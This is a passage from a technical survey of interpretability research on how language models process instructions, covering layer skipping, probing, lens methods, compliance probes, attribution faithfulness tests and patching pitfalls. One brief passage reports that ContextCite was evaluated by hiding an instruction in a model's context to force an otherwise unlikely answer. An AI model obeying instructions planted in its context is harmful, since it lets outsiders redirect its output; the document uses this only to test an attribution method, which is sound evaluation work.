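These heads seem to specialise in choosing between sources. Removing 30 of them lowered accuracy on the IFEval benchmark only from 66.4% to 65.3%, so they do not carry instructions in general. The heads for following text are mostly different from those for following images, and a request for a French summary may well depend on another set of heads.

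### Removing a layer only while the model reads the prompt

Skipping a whole layer is a coarser intervention than blocking one route, which leaves the layer's other work intact. If the layer is skipped throughout, any damage could arise while the model processes the prompt or while it generates the answer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, separate the two by skipping the layer only while the model processes the prompt, then restoring it for the answer. Any effect on the rest of the answer must then come through the stored keys and values of the prompt's tokens, or through the first answer token, which the model chooses before the layer is restored.

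They measure how much skipping layer $s$ changes what a later layer $l$ adds to the residual stream. If $\Delta_l$ is the vector it normally adds and $\bar\Delta_l$ the one it adds after the intervention, the disturbance is

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l\rVert}$$

A value of 0.5 means the difference is half as long as the original vector. In Qwen3-8B, on school mathematics problems, skipping middle layers while the model processed the prompt caused the largest disturbances while it wrote its answer. The middle layers also mattered most when Zhang, Shen and colleagues left an earlier layer running and only subtracted its contribution from the input of a later one.

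The disturbance doesn't measure whether the answer changed, and the prompts contained no instruction apart from the problem itself. Skipping a layer for the whole prompt would also remove its processing of both the article and the instruction "Summarize in French". To study the instruction, one could skip the layer only at the instruction tokens and check whether the summary is still in French.

Work on making models faster provides related evidence about what later layers need from the prompt. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) presents a model that keeps most prompt tokens only in the first $K$ layers. In later layers, the answer's tokens can attend to one another but not to the prompt. Generation can become unstable when these layers have almost nothing to attend to at the start of an answer, so the model keeps the beginning-of-text marker in all layers. That marker is the usual attention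 sink, so it probably helps by absorbing attention. Because the model needs fine-tuning to work this way, it is evidence of what a transformer can learn to do without, not of how ordinary models work.

*Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) examines models that run the same layers several times in a loop. On a question-answering benchmark, reducing the number of loops from 32 to 16 at ordinary prompt positions lowered the model Huginn's accuracy by about 0.23 percentage points. Doing the same at the final position as well lowered it by another 1.74 points, so the extra loops mattered more at that one position than at the rest of the prompt combined. Both losses are small, but one would expect this pattern if useful computation continues at the last position after the other tokens have passed on their information.

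### Where the instruction resides

These experiments seem to put the instruction in different places:

| | Pola and Balasubramanian | Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the prompt | Content, then instruction | Instruction, then content | Image and text, then instruction |
| Tokens they changed or cut off | Keyword | Last instruction token | All instruction tokens |
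| Intervention | Swap between two instructions | Insertion into a prompt without one | Blocking of attention |
| Where the instruction acts | At the keyword, until the onset | At the final punctuation mark, in several layers | At the instruction tokens, into the deeper layers |

The tasks differ in prompt order, which limits what the instruction tokens can do. They can attend to the content and compute the answer only if they come after it. Otherwise the causal mask prevents this, and they can only store a description of the task for later tokens to use. The evidence gathering that Zhang, Xu and colleagues observed therefore could not happen in the prompts of Bigoulaeva and colleagues, or in a prompt like "Summarize in French" followed by an article.

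Pola and Balasubramanian find that the keyword stops mattering, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues find that the instruction tokens remain important into the deeper layers. Both studies put the instruction last, so order doesn't explain the difference, which probably comes from the method. In the first study, the keyword "glyph" loses its effect when information moves from it to the words about the answer's format. The second study treats the whole instruction as one group, so information that moves between its words stays within the group. This information may also pass through the final full stop, which carries instruction vectors in OLMo-2.

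The interventions also differ in what counts as success. Inserting a state into a prompt without an instruction only has to make the right answer somewhat more likely. A swap has to overcome any copies of the original instruction that remain elsewhere. If the model had spread the instruction over ten tokens, inserting the state from one of them might help a little, swapping it might never flip the answer, and blocking it might have no effect.

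All three sets of results are compatible with information about the instruction starting at its keywords, collecting at later tokens and reaching the final position in the second half of the network or earlier. No one has shown this in a single model. Showing it would require running the same prompts with the instruction before and after the text, and patching every position and layer, including the tokens between the keyword and the end. For the French summary, this would show whether the model's choice of first word still depends directly on the activations at "French", or instead on information already passed to the article's tokens.

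## Probing: what hidden states reveal about an instruction

Patching can show that a hidden state affects the answer without showing what the state contains. To study its contents, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe. They collect hidden states from many prompts, label each one with a property, such as whether the instruction asks for French, and train the probe to predict the label. They then test it on states they left out of training.

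The most common kind is a linear probe. With weights $w$ and a constant $b$, it predicts that the property is present when

$$w\cdot h + b > 0$$

so it measures how far the hidden state $h$ lies along one direction and applies a threshold.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe can predict a property accurately because the hidden states encode it or because the probe itself has learned to work it out. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a hidden state preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "French" might always count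 as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the one assigned to each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard (all values are in per cent or percentage points):

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
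|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points of accuracy over the linear one, but it also memorises random labels almost perfectly. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points compared with 31.4). Small differences in probe accuracy between layers are therefore weak evidence about where a model encodes something.

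*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that hidden states cannot encode the random labels. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A hidden state that identifies the word contains what a probe needs to look up the random label, so a high control score doesn't reflect the probe alone.

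Controls also have to account for likely confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B. Similarly, a probe that predicts whether a summary will be in French would need a control that shuffles labels among articles of similar length.

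Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. Later layers multiply the hidden state by their weight matrices, which may map the probe's direction to zero. The probe would then be accurate, but removing that component from the state would leave the output unchanged, apart from a slight effect on normalisation. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need to intervene on the state and measure the output. A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, because the state could encode the information nonlinearly.

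### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two other methods need no labelled property. The logit lens takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it came from the last:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(N(h_n^{\ell})\,W_U\big)$$

The result is a ranking of next tokens at each layer. It is often unreliable in early layers, whose hidden states may represent information differently from the final-layer states that the unembedding matrix normally takes as input. The tuned lens corrects for this by first applying a learned linear map and adding a learned constant vector, both specific to each layer. Researchers train these on ordinary text so that the ranking matches the model's final prediction. Nie and colleagues found with this tool that when a model answers successfully, its predicted tokens switch to the intended language only in the last few layers.

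Both methods show only which next token a state favours, not everything it encodes. In the middle of an English article, for example, the likely next word is English even if the hidden state also encodes the user's request for French. The tuned lens can also pick up information that merely correlates with the final prediction, so, like a probe, it can detect information that the model does not use.

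### Probing the text and the answer separately

An instruction might change how a model represents the text it is about to judge, or only what the model does with that representation when it answers. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, call these two stages processing and production, and argue that instructions mainly affect the second. They used five tasks with yes/no answers:

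| Task | Question about the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Is it grammatical? | "The patient care for Adam." |
| StereoSet | Does it contain a stereotype? | A strong mover carries a couch |
| oLMpics | Is its reasoning consistent? | "It was really manly, it was really unmanly." |
| EWOK | Is it plausible? | Ali is Wei's child and 35 years older |
| ToM | Is the last sentence correct, given the story? | A banana is in the cupboard after someone moved it to the basket |

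The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each prompt put the instruction before the text (the "sample"), put it after the sample, or replaced it with four labelled examples. At every layer, Waldis and colleagues trained separate linear probes to predict the correct answer from the average hidden state of the sample tokens and from that of the output tokens. They trained each probe 20 times with different splits and random seeds. The probes were highly selective, and nonlinear probes gave similar curves.

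| | Sample tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest spread in probe accuracy across arrangements | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Rank correlation of probe accuracy with the model's own accuracy | −0.15 | 0.62 |

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which compares how the two measures order every pair of cases. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.62 means the order is the same for 81% of pairs, and a τ of −0.15 means it is the same for 42.5%.

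These correlations combine models, tasks and arrangements, so they partly reflect differences between tasks. Models may do poorly on a task even when its answer is easy to read from the sample tokens. Within individual tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 for sample tokens and from 0.22 to 0.70 for output tokens. It was higher for output tokens in all five tasks, but the difference was smaller than in the combined data.

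Part of the correlation at the output tokens may also be automatic. Each answer is a single token, and if the hidden state comes from the position where the model has already written "yes", a probe can read that word and be about as accurate as the model. The probes' predictions matched the model's answers most closely in the early layers, where the written word should be easiest to read. Probing the final position before the model writes anything would avoid this problem.

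The model's own accuracy changed little between arrangements, from about 63% with the sample first to 66% with the instruction first, but individual answers changed more. The two arrangements with instructions gave the same answer 77% of the time, while either one agreed with the four-example arrangement only 58% to 60% of the time. Two models with 65% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 54.5% of yes/no questions, so the errors made with instructions and with examples overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance.

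### Does the instruction change how the model represents the text?

When the instruction comes before the sample, the sample tokens can attend to it in every layer, but when the sample comes first, the causal mask prevents this. Probe accuracy at the sample tokens was nearly the same in both orders, so the instruction did little to make the correct answer easier to decode from their hidden states. The models also did the task almost as well when the sample came first.

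But stable accuracy doesn't mean that the hidden states are the same. Suppose the instruction adds the same vector $v$ to every sample's hidden state. A newly trained probe can keep its weights and change only its constant:

$$w\cdot(h+v) + (b - w\cdot v) = w\cdot h + b$$

The probe's accuracy does not depend on the length of $v$. The vector could encode "judge the grammar" or "answer in French" and be essential to the output, but a probe for grammaticality would not detect it. This could plausibly happen, since Stolfo and colleagues found that unrelated requests sharing an instruction can have similar hidden states at the final position.

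An appendix experiment by Waldis and colleagues has the same limitation. It replaced the instruction with an unrelated question about how often the letter "a" appears in the text. Probe accuracy for the original judgment fell by 10 points at the output tokens but only 2 points at the sample tokens. The models therefore represent properties such as grammaticality even when the prompt is about something else. Testing whether the new instruction changed the representation of the text would also require probing for the count of "a", with and without that question before the text. A probe trained to identify which instruction came before the sample would be an even more direct test.

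The division into sample and output tokens also leaves out the instruction tokens. When the instruction comes last, the model may work out the answer at those tokens, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues observed, and neither group of probes would detect that step.

### Blocking the instruction

Waldis and colleagues used attention blocking to test for cause and effect in prompts where the instruction comes first. When they blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction, the models' accuracy fell by 58 percentage points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the sample tokens and 3 points at the output tokens. When they blocked only the sample tokens from attending to it, the models' accuracy fell by 4 points, and probe accuracy at the sample tokens again fell by 0.8 points. The two 0.8-point drops are not independent evidence, because both interventions cut the same links into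 the sample tokens, which later tokens cannot affect.

Blocking the instruction lowered accuracy by 58 points, from about 66% to 8%. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50% if the two answers were equally common, so loss of judgment can explain only about 16 points of the drop, unless the models began to prefer the wrong answer. The blocked instruction also contained the request to reply only with "yes" or "no", so the models probably stopped giving answers in that form. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this confound and treat the 58 points as an upper limit on the effect they want to measure.

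Blocking only the sample tokens avoids much of this problem, because the output can still attend to the instruction directly. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell by 13 points on the grammar task, hardly changed on EWOK and oLMpics, and rose by 6 points on ToM. So on the grammar task, the sample tokens normally pass on information from the instruction that helps the model answer. Yet probe accuracy at those tokens fell by no more than about 2 points, so a probe for grammaticality must miss most of this information, as it would miss the added vector $v$.

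Blocking also weakens the link between the output tokens and behaviour. After blocking, the models almost stopped giving the correct answer, but the output tokens still encoded it almost as well as before. In another test, Waldis and colleagues reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which lowered accuracy by up to 20.9 points. The appendix text reports only a minor effect on the information in either group of tokens, although a figure caption calls the effect on output tokens substantial. Output tokens can therefore contain information that does not determine the model's answer.

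The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. In short yes/no judgments, instructions have little effect on how easily a linear probe can read the correct answer from the text's tokens. The instruction could still affect those tokens' hidden states in other ways, and the grammar result suggests it does. Waldis and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to longer outputs. If a model is asked to summarize an article in French, for example, the article's tokens might carry the request for French to the final position even if probes for the article's content gave the same results with and without that request.

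### Larger models and instruction tuning

Unlike most studies, Waldis and colleagues also tested larger models, up to 32 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, task information rose by 46% at the output tokens and 30% at the sample tokens. For OLMo-2, it rose by 30% and 20%. In Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, task information at the output tokens stayed nearly flat across layers, but it rose much higher in the models with 7 and 32 billion. The larger percentage gains at the output tokens may partly reflect a lower starting point, but a study restricted to small models could still miss much of what happens at those tokens.

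Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to carry out requests, also had its main effect at the output. It barely changed the probe curves for sample tokens but raised those for output tokens, most of all on EWOK, oLMpics and ToM. Waldis and colleagues take this as support for the idea that instruction tuning teaches a model to express what it already encodes.

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt without using probes. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on more than 60 tasks and other copies on a single task each. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, which is high when two models represent the same pairs of prompts as similar. From layer 10 onwards, the model trained on all the tasks closely resembled the single-task models. The original model did not resemble them on tasks such as translation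 and summarization, so tuning changed the last token's representation considerably.

Zhao and colleagues examined only the last token, and the probes on sample tokens tested only for the correct answer, so neither study shows that tuning leaves hidden states in the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Predicting compliance

A probe can also predict whether the model will comply. *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2025) combined five types of instruction with the same 100 writing tasks. The instructions told the model to include certain keywords, avoid them, use them a given number of times, leave placeholders or end with a set phrase. A program checked whether each response complied, and a linear probe learned to predict the result from the hidden state at the final position.

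In the next table, the AUC columns show the probe's results on tasks or instruction types left out of its training. The other columns show the percentage of responses that followed the instruction, with the hidden state unchanged and after Heo and colleagues moved it in a random direction or along the probe's direction.

| Model | AUC, new tasks | AUC, new instruction types | Normal | Random direction | Probe's direction |
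|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 57 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 61 | 54 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 58 | 56 | 64 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 71 | 63 | 74 |

The probe worked well when it had seen the same types of instruction with other tasks, but it was close to chance on a new type. Training on 24 other types instead of four didn't help. Heo and colleagues conclude that before models start writing, they have some internal indication of whether they will comply, but no single direction represents this for every kind of instruction.

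A simpler explanation fits both AUC columns. Some types of instruction are easier than others, and a probe could identify the type and predict its usual success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model follows one type 90% of the time and another 30%. With equal numbers of each, a probe that detects only the type would get an AUC of

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.7 + \tfrac12\,(0.9\times 0.1 + 0.3\times 0.7)}{(0.9+0.3)(0.1+0.7)} \approx 0.81$$

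A probe that had learned only the success rate of each instruction type would do just as well on new tasks but would not be useful on a new type. Success rates did differ between types. Phi-3, which had the highest AUC, always followed the instruction to use keywords a given number of times, for example. Calculating the AUC separately within each type would show how well the probe predicts the success of individual responses, but the AUCs for new tasks appear to pool the types.

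The last column is better evidence that the direction matters, because it comes from an intervention. Heo and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights $w$ to the hidden state in the last layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

This raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, whereas random directions lowered it. The proportion of high-quality responses did not fall. The probe was trained on the same prompts used for this test, but results were only slightly worse with separate test prompts.

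Still, the effect may not depend on any internal representation of compliance. If the vector was added after the last attention block, and only at the final position, it could directly affect only the first word of the response. Ignoring normalisation, it would shift each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. The vector may therefore increase compliance just by favouring opening words that lead to more compliant responses.

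To interpret the direction, Heo and colleagues took 20 prompts with forbidden keywords and changed the wording, the task or the difficulty of the instruction. In the two Llama models, rewording moved the hidden state more closely along the direction than the other changes did. They suggest this explains why rephrasing a prompt can make a model follow it, but the analysis does not measure whether the models followed the reworded prompts more often.

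### One mechanism or several

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) looked for a general representation of compliance in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Their nine tasks ranged from writing a given number of words to producing JSON or a text with a particular sentiment. They trained a specialist probe for each task and a general probe on all nine. Averaged over layers and positions, the general probe had an accuracy of 0.72 in Llama, 0.68 in Gemma and 0.63 in Qwen. The specialist probes averaged 0.76, 0.75 and 0.71, respectively.

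The information also appeared at different layers for different tasks. Probes for character counts, word counts, JSON and forbidden words scored above 0.9 in the first layers, while those for topic, sentiment, toxicity and formality peaked in later layers. A few probes trained for one task also worked on others. Llama's topic probe, for example, scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and forbidden words.

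To test whether tasks rely on shared information, Rocchetti and Ferrara removed from the hidden states every direction that a linear probe for one task could use. They trained a probe, removed its direction and repeated this until accuracy fell below 0.55. They then measured the damage to another task's probe as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.5}$$

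A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a score of 0.5 because the probe has lost half of its advantage over chance. Removing one task's directions damaged only a few other probes, and often the effect did not hold in reverse. Removing the general probe's directions hardly affected most specialist probes. But this test never checks the model's output, so it shows only which information the probes share, which may differ from what the model needs to comply.

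Rocchetti and Ferrara also report that probe accuracy stayed near chance until the response began, then rose to between 0.85 and 0.95. They conclude that models monitor compliance while writing and do little planning beforehand. This seems to contradict Heo and colleagues, whose probes worked before the response, but the difference probably comes from the data. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected responses from four models and existing texts, then created failures by pairing correct responses with the wrong prompts, such as a 20-word sentence with a request for five words. Because of the causal mask, the hidden states before the response are the same whichever response follows, so a probe could hardly use them to predict the label. The probes' later accuracy shows that hidden states reflect whether a given text fits the prompt, but not that a model checks its own writing this way.

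In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues approach the question through function vectors, which carry a task from one prompt to another. They ran about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with either an instruction or ten examples. For each attention head, they averaged its output at the final position over prompts the model answered correctly. They then inserted this average, $\bar a$, into a prompt $\tilde P$ without useful information about the task, and scored the head by how much the correct answer $y$ gained in probability:

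$$\text{score} = p(y \mid \tilde P,\ \text{head output} = \bar a) - p(y \mid \tilde P)$$

The function vector is the sum of $\bar a$ over the 20 heads with the highest average scores across tasks. Adding it to the residual stream a third of the way through the network, with no instruction in the prompt, raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. This shows that the model can use the information in these vectors, which a probe alone cannot establish.

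In the Llama 3.1 8B models, function vectors from instructions and from examples shared only 4 of their 20 heads, even fewer than in the 3B models. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests they contain different information, but adding the same vector twice sometimes helped as much. Instruction vectors were much more effective in tuned models than in base models. In three of the base models Davidson and colleagues tested, adding the instruction vector from the tuned version raised accuracy almost to the tuned version's level. Those base models could evidently use a task representation even though they were poor at producing one from an instruction.

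All three studies are evidence against a single, easily identified representation. Heo and colleagues found no compliance direction that works across instruction types, Rocchetti and Ferrara found that specialist probes outperform a general one, and Davidson and colleagues found that the same task has partly different representations depending on how the user presents it. The first two results concern whether a response complies, while the third concerns what the task is, so the findings are consistent but don't confirm one another.

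They are also compatible with a shared mechanism. A head that copies any instruction to the final position would help with every task, but the copied vectors for "use no commas" and "summarize in French" could point in unrelated directions. A probe trained on the first would then fail on the second, even though the same head carried both. Davidson and colleagues caution that their method did not find a common representation, but that this doesn't prove none exists.

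## Checking whether a measure is valid

Suppose a user asks for a summary in French and the model writes it in English. The word "French" may have low Influence but a high gradient score, and a probe may detect it at the final position. These results can't all explain the failure, and choosing between them requires a test that doesn't depend on the scores.

### Deletion tests

The most common tests delete tokens and run the model again. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the output to explain and $r$ the tokens with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's probability without $r$, and sufficiency is the drop when only $r$ remains:

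$$\text{comp} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{suff} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

If the scores are right, comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency close to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts its summary in French with a probability of 0.80. The probability falls to 0.05 without the word "French" and rises to 0.90 when the prompt contains only the instruction. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. The sufficiency result is of little use here because deleting the article also deletes the English text that competes with the instruction.

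Logits are a better choice than probabilities for computing comprehensiveness, as they are for gradients. If a model starts its response in English with a probability of 99.9%, and deleting the instruction raises this to 99.99%, comprehensiveness is close to zero even though the gap between the logits has grown by 2.3.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, also test the scores of tokens outside the top few. They remove random sets of sentences from the context and check whether the scores predict the results. If $v_i$ is 1 when sentence $i$ stays and 0 when it goes, and $\tau_i$ is its score, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, over many random sets, between

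$$p(y \mid \text{remaining sentences}) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i v_i\,\tau_i$$

These numbers mean little without a baseline, because deleting almost any large part of a prompt changes the output. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore keeps the highest-scoring 20% of tokens and compares the result with 50 random sets of the same size. The "win rate" is the share of random sets that preserve less of the original prediction. The paper tests attention and gradient scores in seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on four classification datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the win rate was below 50%, so the top-scoring tokens did worse than random ones. Fourteen of these 18 used gradient scores. Six of the 18 were within three points of 50% and may be due to chance.

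A separate test on steps in chains of reasoning shows that raw scores can be misleading. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of questions, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.95, but the win rate was only 19%.

### Unusual prompts

Deleting "French" from "Summarize in French" leaves "Summarize in", and deleting the whole instruction leaves an article with no request. Such prompts are rare in training, so the model may respond to their unusual form as well as to the missing information.

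Basu and Chakraborty measured how much this matters by replacing the low-scoring tokens with words from other examples instead of deleting them. For attention scores in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. In 5 of 28 comparisons using attention scores, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold they require as evidence of faithfulness. Replacement can also bias the result, since the new words may push the model towards another answer.

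A gentler test masks each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this rewards methods whose scores are high on average, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept about 80 words and achieved a sufficiency of 0.132 (in this version, higher is better). Attention and the gradient methods kept about 20 words and scored between 0.052 and 0.089. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$ that makes the average equal a target $\pi$:

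$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

All methods then keep the same expected share of the $m$ tokens. Even so, in most cases they beat random scores only when they kept more than half of the text.

Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on incomplete inputs before the test. Basu and Chakraborty object that this evaluates a different model from the one in use. For a language instruction, replacing "French" with "German" avoids most of these difficulties, because the prompt remains natural and its length hardly changes. But this measures the effect of asking for French instead of German, not the effect of having an instruction at all.

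### Random weights and tokens that should score zero

A randomisation test recomputes the scores after replacing the model's learned weights with random ones. If the heat map looks much the same, it mostly reflects the architecture or the prompt. Rollout does badly by this standard, since it gives nearly all the credit to the start of the prompt even when attention is uniform.

Chowdhury's comparison of a Qwen2 model before and after training was a randomisation test for gradients. The gradients were already biased towards the beginning and end of the text before training. This bias reflects the untrained network's real sensitivity to those positions, so a high gradient at the start of a prompt is weak evidence that the model has learned to follow instructions there. A measure can also pass the test and still be wrong, because passing only shows that its scores depend on the learned weights.

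A score should also be zero for tokens that had no effect, but it is hard to say which tokens those are. Suppose a model has two inputs, a signal plus noise, $x_1 = y + n$, and the noise alone, $x_2 = n$. The model recovers the signal by computing $x_1 - x_2$. The second input has no statistical relation to $y$, but the gradient of the output with respect to it is −1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give such "suppressor" variables non-zero scores. These scores are wrong if the aim is to find inputs related to the correct answer, but right if the aim is to explain what the model did, because the model used $x_2$.

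The extra key with a zero value vector in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* is a clearer case. Attention weights would give it a high score, and norm-based analysis would give it zero. But even this key has an indirect effect, because deleting it would increase the attention weights on all the other tokens.

### Tasks with a known answer

Some tasks are designed so that the cause of the output is known in advance. To test ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid an instruction in a model's context that made it give an answer it would not otherwise have given. The method ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but these instructions strongly affected the output. A measure that finds them may still miss a request for French that affected the output only weakly.

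In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) controlled what three models knew by fine-tuning them on one collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked questions with six passages in the prompt, three from that collection and three from another, and tested four attribution methods that measure or approximate the effect of removing passages. Fine-tuning changed the passage rankings considerably, and each model's rankings before and after agreed by only 0.34 to 0.56 out of 1. When they used the scores to identify passages from the training texts, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

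Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage supporting the answer should keep its score even if the model already knows the content. Whether it should depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the model would give the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly predicts the effect of removing the passage. "Summarize in French" may similarly get a low score when the article is in French, because the model would have written French anyway. The low score would be misleading only if someone took it to mean that the model couldn't follow the instruction.

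Knowing where a passage came from also doesn't establish how the model used it. The subject–verb tests have the same weakness. Tests on small models trained on artificial rules avoid it, but a measure that works on those models may fail on Mistral-7B.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, others may compensate, which makes the removed component look less important than it was. This is called self-repair. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small in 2022, in a task where the model completes a sentence about Mary and John. After they removed the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads took over part of the copying. In 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported that later layers also compensate for the removal of a whole attention layer. This happened even in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random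 parts of a network during training, so self-repair isn't just a result of dropout.

The size of the compensation is the difference between a head's direct contribution to the logit gap and how much the gap falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 2 to the gap, but removing it lowers the gap by only 0.5, changes elsewhere in the network have made up for the other 1.5. Bouger and colleagues would have needed this comparison to support their suggestion that other parts of the network compensated for the heads they removed.

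Normalisation alone can produce part of the effect of removing a head. Suppose the final hidden state is $(4, 3)$, only the first coordinate affects the choice of language, and one head supplied 2 of that coordinate's 4. After normalisation to length 1, the first coordinate is 0.80. Without the head, the state is $(2, 3)$ and the normalised value is 0.55. With the original divisor it would have been 0.40, so rescaling reduces the head's measured contribution by more than a third. Normalisation may matter less when whole sentences are removed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removed sentences from yes/no questions with a supporting text and found that the indirect effects through normalisation were small.

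One remedy is to hold the later components at their original values, which isolates the direct contribution. Huang and Chan do this for the attention weights in one version of their test. Another remedy is to remove several components together, which can also reveal joint effects like those in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. Holding the rest fixed shows what the head did in this run, while removing the head and letting the rest respond shows whether it was necessary.

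### Patching and dormant routes

Patching can make a component look more important than it is. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 how this happens when researchers replace only the part of a hidden state that lies along one direction. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 4 when the prompt asks for French and 0 when it asks for German, but no later layer uses it. The second would make the model write French if it rose, but it is 0 for both prompts, so neither coordinate transmits the instruction.

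Now take the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, and copy the French run's component along $v$ into the German run:

$$(0,0) + \big[(4,0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (2,2)$$

The second coordinate is now 2, so the model writes French. The experiment appears to show that $v$ carries the instruction, even though the patch has activated a route that neither prompt uses. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a feed-forward block of GPT-2 on the name task.

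Copying the whole state would have given $(4, 0)$ and no French, which exposes the problem in this example. Whole-state patching is safer but can still mislead, because it also mixes two runs. Researchers can also check whether the patched values fall within the range that ordinary prompts produce.

### Can attention be an explanation?

Two papers from 2019 disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output, largely because they expected different things of an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain an output, very different weights should lead to a different output. They found that the weights correlated poorly with gradients, and that they could often change the weights greatly with little effect on the prediction. If two tokens have the same value vector, for instance, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same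 result as 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights can't show which token was responsible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that an output can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input, whereas a trained model computes all its weights with the same parameters. So they trained complete models to make similar predictions with different weights. In another test, they gave the original weights to a simpler classifier, which did better with them than with uniform weights. The original weights therefore contained useful information about the task, even if other weights could have produced the same predictions.

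Jain and Wallace's standard is the relevant one for the English summary, because to tell whether low attention to "French" caused the failure, we need to know whether more attention would have changed the result. But both papers studied small recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer, so their experiments don't answer this question for a model with hundreds of heads.

Later work has settled part of it. Averaging attention over all heads is unreliable: in the ContextCite experiments, it came close to the best method on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The weights of individual heads can nevertheless predict the effects of deletion. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scored part of a prompt by

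$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

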